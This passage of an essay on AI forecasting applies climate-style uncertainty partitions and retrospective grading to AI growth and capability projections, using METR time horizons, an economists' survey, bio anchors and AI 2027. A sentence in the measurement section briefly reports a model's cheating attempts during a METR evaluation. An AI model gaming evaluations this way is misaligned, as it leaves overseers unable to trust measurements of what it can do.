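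The 5.1% has two parts: 4.9% is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3% is disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is. (The parts add up to 5.2% because of rounding.) Disagreement about growth given the scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about the rapid scenario's likelihood.

The 0.3% is so small because economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of only about eight percentage points, and that scenario adds only about one point to growth. A typical disagreement about its probability therefore changes expected growth by 0.08 points, while the growth forecasts of economists who assume the same scenario typically differ by 0.6 points.

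This comparison leaves out the much wider disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points of growth, so including this disagreement would raise the 0.3% to perhaps 2% and leave the ranking unchanged.

A stronger reason for doubt is that respondents might imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Some of their disagreement about growth would then be about capabilities. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was limited. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

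The survey also included few people with the most extreme expectations. The median AI expert forecast 5.3% growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, far below the 30% at the top of Cunningham's table. Karger and colleagues capped GDP growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, lower than some AI experts had forecast, so that outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. They suspect that respondents relied too heavily on historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

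Published forecasts don't always reflect what their authors believe. The 30% growth figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author has said he doesn't personally expect such growth over the next ten years.

The lowest forecast in Cunningham's table, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows how hard it is to separate uncertainty about AI from uncertainty about economics. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that automation will cut labour costs by 27% in each. Productivity then rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. If AI could affect every task, the gain would be five times as large, or about 3.6%. If automation were also profitable in every case, the gain would be about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year.

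Acemoglu's method is meant for small changes, so the last figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that more capable AI alone wouldn't make his forecast match GATE's. GATE also assumes that the economy reinvests its output in more digital workers, which is a claim about economics. Whether automation is profitable depends on both AI's capabilities and economics. The survey counts an AI ability only if it is as cheap as human labour, so the scenario already covers much of the question of profitability.

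Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also locates the disagreement in economics and attributes it largely to production bottlenecks, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. A Carnegie Endowment review (2026) treats the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as a single dispute, which may describe public debate more realistically.

For the economists in the survey, Karger and colleagues have the better evidence. They compare their results with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that asked similar questions in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in their own sample. Yet the panel's median growth forecast for 2030 in that scenario was 3.0%, compared with 3.3% in their sample. This shows that economists can be much more optimistic about AI without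 expecting more growth from it, although the two samples contain different people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. None of this evidence explains why the median economist's forecast differs from that of someone who expects 30% growth, and Cunningham may be right about that.

### Why the survey isn't a climate-style partition

Karger and colleagues' scenarios, like the OECD's four futures, begin with a level of capability. They therefore combine how much compute developers buy and what they achieve with it, which a climate-style partition would separate.

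Compute can also affect the economy within a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists limits on energy, chips and the speed of data-centre construction among the reasons economists gave for modest growth. These limits could restrict how many copies of a capable AI system businesses can run. Some of the uncertainty within scenarios is therefore uncertainty about inputs.

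That share also includes ordinary economic noise, since a recession, a trade war or a fall in immigration would change GDP growth even if AI stopped improving. A wide range for growth in the rapid scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the forecasters' uncertainty is about AI. The variance in that scenario is 3.9, compared with 1.9 in the other two combined, so about half of it probably has something to do with AI. Asking forecasters for their range if AI stayed at its present level would give a better estimate.

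Climate scientists don't have a close equivalent of the 78.7% either, because each of their models gives a single forced response to an emissions path, while a forecaster gives a distribution. That distribution combines uncertainty about the response with uncertainty from chance events, which would remain even if the response were known.

The survey suggests that even if the compute path completely determined which capability scenario happened, knowing the path would remove less than a tenth of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. This leaves aside any direct effect of building data centres on GDP. The share could be far larger for most forecasts of AI itself, because the outcomes they predict depend much more directly on compute.

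### A partition of the time horizon

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. It applies the climate method to the 50% time horizon, with compute paths as the scenarios. It measures growth in doublings since the forecast was made, so growth from one hour to two counts as much as growth from one week to two.

Three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 serve as three accounts of how the time horizon responds to compute:

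| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 |

The three rates average 2.92 doublings a year. They differ from that average by −1.07, −0.13 and +1.20, and the average of the squared differences is 0.863.

There are two compute paths, with equal weight. On both, compute grows at its past rate for two years. On one it then continues, and on the other its growth rate halves. The time horizon's growth slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so a year at half speed adds as many doublings as half a year at full speed. If a and b are the numbers of full-speed years on the two paths, then

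M = 0.863 × (a² + b²) / 2

S = [2.92 × (a − b) / 2]²

M is response uncertainty and S is scenario uncertainty. M contains squares because the three responses move apart at a constant rate, so doubling the number of years quadruples the variance. Measurement uncertainty adds a constant 0.47, which corresponds to METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

After one year the paths are still identical. M is 0.863, S is zero, and the total is 1.33. After four years, a is 4 and b is 3:

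M = 0.863 × (16 + 9) / 2 = 10.8

S = (2.92 × 0.5)² = 2.1

The total variance, including measurement, is 13.4. One standard deviation is therefore about 3.7 doublings, which makes the time horizon about 13 times longer or shorter. After six years, a is 6 and b is 4, so M is 22.4 and S is 8.6.

A harsher scenario can replace the halving. If compute growth stops completely after two years, b stays at 2. The shares in each case are as follows, with some rows not adding up to 100% because of rounding:

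| Second compute path | Years ahead | Response | Scenario | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Growth halves after two years | 4 | 81% | 16% | 4% |
| Growth halves after two years | 6 | 71% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Growth stops after two years | 4 | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Growth stops after two years | 6 | 33% | 66% | 1% |

With the halving, response uncertainty is the largest source at every date. With the stop, the two main sources, scenario and response uncertainty, are almost equal after four years, and scenario uncertainty is twice as large after six.

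The calculation treats compute paths and responses as independent, although investment probably follows progress. Their effects also interact, because the gap between the responses depends on how much compute grows. In the stop scenario, this interaction makes up about 5% of the total after four years and 7% after six. That is close to the 5% that Yip and colleagues found for climate, and it doesn't change the ranking here.

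### Which compute paths to include

With these three responses and two equally weighted paths, scenario uncertainty exceeds response uncertainty only when the slower path has accumulated less than about half as many full-speed years as the faster one. If the slower path drops to half speed after two years, this never happens, because its first two years at full speed keep its total above half. If it stops after two years, scenario uncertainty becomes larger after about year four, when the faster path has accumulated four full-speed years and the slower one still has two.

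The date at which the paths separate therefore matters a great deal. Four years ahead, the shares of response and scenario uncertainty would be:

| Paths separate after | If growth halves | If growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% and 32% | 27% and 71% |
| 2 years | 81% and 16% | 49% and 48% |
| 3 years | 92% and 4% | 81% and 16% |

Two years is a reasonable guess for how long scenario paths take to separate if they are specified in chips, because developers order capacity far ahead and large data centres take a long time to build. Paths specified in training operations could separate much sooner, since a developer can halt training within a day. So two forecasters could rank the sources of uncertainty differently just because they measure compute at different stages.

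Halved compute growth is also a more realistic scenario than no growth. OpenAI's spending plans already imply that its compute will grow at roughly half its past rate. For compute to stop growing, developers would have to go for years buying only enough chips to replace old ones.

The stop therefore seems to deserve less weight than continued growth. If the stop had a probability of 10%, scenario uncertainty would make up 30% of the variance after six years instead of 66%, and response uncertainty would make up 69%. The stop would need a probability of nearly a quarter for scenario uncertainty to become the largest source at that date. A forecaster who claims that the compute path is the main unknown has to defend both an extreme scenario and a fairly high probability for it.

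### Which responses to include

METR's three doubling times are a poor substitute for a set of climate models because they come from the same measurements and differ only in the start date of the fit. Each period that starts later is contained in those that start earlier. If progress has accelerated, the 196.5-day figure describes past progress and is no longer a candidate for the future doubling time.

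The largest source of uncertainty may also lie outside these three. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier pace possible. It was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

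If this is right, the response to compute is changing, and a forecast that assumes a fixed number of doublings a year understates how fast progress could be. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it uses tasks whose results are easy to verify.

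In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for slower responses. He says that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so success on benchmarks may not carry over. A few months at one company can't establish a trend, and the 80% time horizon on real work isn't the outcome partitioned here. But his argument makes it harder to rule out a doubling time longer than 196.5 days.

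Small changes to the set of responses change the shares a lot. The next table shows the effect of adding a doubling time of 44.3 days (half of METR's shortest), adding one of 393 days (twice its longest), or leaving out the 196.5-day figure. Each cell gives the shares of response and scenario uncertainty.

| Responses | Growth halves, 4 years ahead | Growth halves, 6 years ahead | Growth stops, 6 years ahead |
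|---|---|---|---|
| METR's three | 81% and 16% | 71% and 27% | 33% and 66% |
| Without 196.5 days | 62% and 33% | 48% and 50% | 15% and 84% |
| With 393 days added | 90% and 8% | 85% and 14% | 54% and 45% |
| With 44.3 days added | 94% and 6% | 89% and 10% | 62% and 38% |

Without the slowest of METR's three rates, scenario uncertainty becomes the largest source after six years, even if compute growth only halves. If either of the new responses is added, response uncertainty remains larger than scenario uncertainty even if compute growth stops. Better evidence about the response would therefore make the compute path account for a larger share of the total uncertainty, even with no change in what is known about compute.

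The choice of divisor can also change the ranking. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N multiplies M by 1.5 and S by 2, because there are three responses and two paths. In the stop scenario, this turns the near tie after four years into 42% for response uncertainty and 56% for scenario uncertainty. With so few cases, a difference of ten percentage points between two sources means very little.

### Measurement, chance and very long horizons

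Measurement uncertainty matters mainly in short forecasts, where the value of 0.47 may be too low. In METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under the usual rule corresponds to a variance of about 0.59. If the model's cheating attempts were excluded, the variance would exceed 6, seven times the response uncertainty after one year.

The forecaster's starting point is also measured. If that measurement has an independent error of the same size, the variance from measurement doubles to 0.94. Measurement error is then the largest source of uncertainty after one year, at 52% of the total variance, ahead of response uncertainty at 48%. After four years, measurement error still makes up only about 7% if compute growth halves.

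Even so, holding the measurement variance constant for six years is optimistic. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The partition omits internal variability because nobody has a good estimate of it. The random timing of discoveries gives a rough idea of its size. With five equal improvements a year and algorithmic progress of 3x a year, chance would add a variance of about 0.5 after five years, which is about as much as measurement adds and far less than the response does. With only one improvement a year, the variance from chance would be about 2.6, or 11% of the total if compute growth halves. It would have to be much larger than this for chance to be the main source of uncertainty several years ahead.

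The largest variances also depend on time horizons that may be meaningless. At 4.12 doublings a year, a 16-hour horizon would exceed 200,000 working years after six years. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, and a disagreement between forecasters over whether the horizon will be 1,000 or 200,000 working years may not matter for any decision.

One remedy is to treat all horizons above a chosen limit as equal. Suppose the limit is 11 doublings from a start of 16 hours, or about 16 working years. If compute growth stops after two years, scenario uncertainty makes up 75% of the variance after six years with this limit, instead of 66% without it, because all three responses reach the limit on the faster path and none does on the slower one. If growth only halves, the share falls from 27% to 16%, because two of the three responses reach the limit on both paths. Measurement uncertainty's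 share rises to 21%, since the limit removes most of the other variance. (This keeps the measurement variance at 0.47, although errors above the limit would no longer matter.) A forecaster therefore has to decide which differences in capability matter before asking what causes most of the uncertainty about them.

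## Separating errors about inputs from errors about the response

Forecasters can't settle in advance which compute paths and responses belong in a partition, but they can check their choices afterwards. If a capability arrives five years later than forecast, companies may have bought less compute than expected, or the compute may have achieved less. Unlike a bare date, a conditional projection can show which happened, because it includes both a path for the input and a rule for the response, and either can be wrong on its own. This is probably its main practical advantage over an unconditional forecast.

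### How climate scientists grade old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. A projection passed if the 95% interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

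They then compared how much warming each projection had for a given amount of forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The ratio of warming to forcing is given in °C per doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. A projection with too much forcing and correspondingly too much warming still has the right ratio. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

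Three of the projections come from a 1988 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, who ran one climate model under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Forcing | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high emissions | Grew 97% faster than observed | Too high | Consistent |
| B, "perhaps the most plausible" | Grew 27% faster than observed | Too high, by about 54% | Consistent |
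| C, drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | Too low | Too high |

In Scenario B, much of the excess warming came from overestimated forcing, particularly from methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response was still about 21% too strong on central estimates. The model passed the ratio test because 21% is within the uncertainty. That uncertainty includes uncertainty about the forcing that actually occurred, which can make the test easier to pass.

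The method is unreliable under Scenario C, in which forcing levels off. The oceans warm slowly, so temperatures keep rising for a while afterward, and the ratio then exaggerates the response. This is why the same climate model failed under Scenario C after passing under the other two scenarios.

Correcting for the input can make a forecast look worse as well as better. A projection that J. M. Mitchell published in 1970 passed the temperature test but failed the ratio test. Several models of that decade left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made their response too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Partly because of such cases, the average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming.

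Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge it well. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* shows the same two comparisons for a selection of the older projections. AI forecasters have even fewer years of observations, though AI capabilities also change much faster relative to their chance fluctuations.

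### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report on when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task people can. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much compute this would take. She then projected how fast effective compute would grow to estimate when it would reach that amount. Her estimates centred on the 2050s.

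Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. She came close on spending and the price of computing power, but ignored the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3x a year, while the later estimate was 3x. Under these assumptions, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year in the later data.

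On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x. *Takeoff speeds update* makes a similar comparison for Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and finds growth of 12x a year where Davidson's model assumed about 2.5x. If Davidson also assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3x, as Astral Codex Ten indicates, it accounts for only about 53% of that gap. Both retrospectives rely on Epoch AI's estimates, so they don't confirm each other. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than 3x.

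Cotra based her figure mainly on a paper about image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early system called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because it would be a broader and less well-defined target. She also warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. Even without her adjustment, the figure would have been far too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the image task being too easy, because later research found much faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks.

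Whether this was an error about inputs or about the response depends on what the scenario includes. Cotra treated algorithmic progress as an input, so in her terms she got an input wrong. If the scenario includes only the path of compute, she forecast the input fairly well but poorly predicted what it would achieve.

The amount of compute that AGI requires is also part of the response, and nobody can check an estimate of it until people agree that some system is an AGI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls this the hard part of the forecast and says Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes her dates, and that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates. But 2030 is itself a forecast, and it agrees with many people's present expectations rather than with an observation.

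*Takeoff speeds update* shows how much each correction could matter for the date at which AI automates the whole economy:

| Correction to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Less effective compute needed | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Correcting growth first brings the date forward by about five years, and then lowering the requirement adds another six. In the opposite order, the requirement accounts for eight years and growth for about three. The share of a past error attributed to each source therefore also depends on the order in which the corrections are made. The lower requirement is also the less well supported correction, because it rests on an estimate that 2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The update concedes that such estimates are hard to ground in evidence.

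### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade because it came with a separate compute forecast. Dean projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year to the end of 2027. He also expected the leading company's share of it to rise, so the company's compute would grow 3.4x a year.

Growth at OpenAI looks close to that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the company expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow about 2.5x a year. Computing power would then grow about 3.3x a year if chips keep improving as they did from 2023 to 2025.

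In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. It found that compute growth was mostly on pace, but progress on its quantitative measures overall was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. That figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, and the graders wanted compute to count for less because most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns what a given amount of compute achieves.

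If compute kept pace with the scenario but capabilities did not, the scenario overstated how strongly capabilities respond to compute. Some results fit this reading. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, and the overall figure of 65% combines these very different measures.

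The result for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The same observations therefore suggest either that the response was about right or that it was about a third slower than predicted. Whether the inputs matched the forecast also depends on which input is measured. The graders thought, with extreme uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they are right, total compute followed the forecast but the largest training run did not.

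One of the lowest scores was for the forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. A grader explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the initial speed-up. Its estimate of the rate of improvement had changed much less. A forecast can therefore appear to miss because forecasters revise the starting point.

By August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions from the grading, including the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One forecaster also described the current model's input data as somewhat rough and not updated since December. The newer grade may be a better guide to the overall pace, but it is less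 useful for determining whether inputs or the response caused the remaining shortfall.

### Whether research compute kept up with time horizons

The same method can test the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to research compute. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that at OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If that ratio is fixed, each doubling time for the time horizon implies a growth rate for research compute:

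| Period or estimate | Doubling time of time horizon | Implied yearly growth of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x |
| METR, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4–4.5 months | 6–8x |
| METR, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x |

OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025. That is far too slow to explain the fastest of these trends, unless research took a rapidly rising share of the total.

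Anthropic comes closer. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the same period a year later, or 4.9 times as much. Because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the later spending buys about 6.4 times as much computing power, enough for it to double about every four and a half months.

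However, a match over one year is weak support for proportionality, because the test requires compute growth to have sped up along with time-horizon growth. Anthropic's total spending on compute had already been growing about 4x a year since 2023, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that spending in the second quarter of 2026 was four times that of a year earlier. Spending on research compute may have grown faster than the total, but no public figures show how fast it grew before 2025. METR's study of the company also ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the company's recent acceleration.

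### Explanations for the gap

The data on research compute are poor. Whitfill and colleagues had to assume that OpenAI spent nothing on running models for users in 2018 and 2022. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between research and serving customers. But bad data could explain the whole gap at OpenAI only if research compute had grown 17x a year instead of the estimated 4x, an error of about 19-fold over two years.

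Errors in measuring the time horizon can't explain much of the gap either. At a doubling time of 88.6 days, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years, compared with 3.7 times at the old pace. METR's later correction of up to 20% removes at most about a third of a doubling, and even an error of a factor of two would remove one of the 4.5 extra doublings. METR published the 88.6-day figure before any model had reached the 16-hour limit of its tests, so the limit matters more for judging whether the fast trend continued through 2026.

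Developers may also have moved compute from experiments to training, but this shift can't be large enough to explain the gap. If a tenth of research compute goes to training and the total grows 4x a year, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues implies that training compute would have to grow about 220x a year to produce a doubling time of 88.6 days. At that rate, training would use all research compute within seven months. If training compute had instead stayed flat, as compute for the largest training run may have, the formula would give a doubling time of more than 12 months.

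A shift to reinforcement learning could still explain the acceleration if each training operation improved the model more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. That would be a change in the response, and it might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate.

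Whitfill and colleagues also don't count the compute that models use to answer questions as research compute, so any gain from letting a reasoning model work longer looks like a stronger response. Anthropic doesn't seem to have shifted spending from research to serving customers, since serving fell from at most 44% of its compute bill to at most 27%. But the compute used for each answer can rise even if that share falls.

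These changes in method are the most likely explanation for much of the acceleration. Astral Codex Ten reports a bend in the trend of time horizons around 2024, when developers began using more compute to generate answers, and Epoch AI (2026) also links faster gains on leading benchmarks to reasoning models. It is less clear whether the changes caused a lasting shift in the growth rate or a single jump. A jump halfway through the two years would have to be about eightfold to produce the extra growth in a straight-line fit. That is large for one discovery, but several smaller gains could add up to it.

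Delays complicate the comparison further. Developers need time to install chips, run experiments and train models, so time horizons in 2024 partly reflect compute growth in 2023 or earlier. This resembles the delayed warming in Hansen's Scenario C, though the delay in AI is probably much shorter.

The evidence counts against a fixed ratio between the growth of time horizons and the growth of research compute. It is weaker evidence on whether a compute slowdown would delay progress, because better methods can speed up progress while compute grows steadily, and progress could still slow sharply if compute growth then halved. Testing whether a slowdown would cause a delay requires a period in which research compute growth clearly falls.

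### What forecasters should record in advance

Such a test will be convincing only if forecasters write down three things before they know the outcome.

- *The input path.* Besides naming the developer and the unit, it should give separate amounts for ordinary training, reinforcement learning, experiments and running models. It also needs a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought Cotra's model was overconfident partly because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.
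- *The response rule.* Anyone should be able to put the actual compute path into the rule and get a projection, so a published graph isn't enough. The rule should include the expected delay and the range of compute growth over which it applies.
- *The outcome measure.* Forecasters should name the version of the test, the harness, the treatment of cheating and the starting value. If the testers later revise the test, they should rescore the old models too, so that a new baseline doesn't look like progress.

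A single number for training compute may no longer be adequate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that one such number determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its forecasts are also now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count as an error in the response. Graders would still need an agreed way to adjust for the pause.

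It also helps to decide beforehand what would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, does this for each of eight major predictions. The essay predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade. It also mentions an earlier audit that checked each driver in the essay's calculations separately. That audit is closer to the climate method because it can show which input was wrong.

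Suppose a forecaster projects that research compute will triple every year for two years and that the time horizon will grow at the same rate, from 16 hours to 144 hours. The ratio below is the horizon's logarithmic growth rate divided by that of compute, and the forecaster assumes it is 1.

| Actual growth of compute | Actual growth of horizon | Horizon after two years | Ratio | What was wrong |
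|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 2x a year | 64 hours | 1.0 | The compute path |
| 3x a year | 2x a year | 64 hours | 0.63 | The response |
| 6x a year | 3x a year | 144 hours | 0.61 | Both |

The horizon is 64 hours in two of these cases, but the forecaster has a reason to change the response rule in only one of them. In the last case, the forecast of 144 hours is correct because the errors cancel, as they did in some of the 1970s climate models. A forecaster who had recorded only the date and the horizon would count it as a success and probably use the same rule again.
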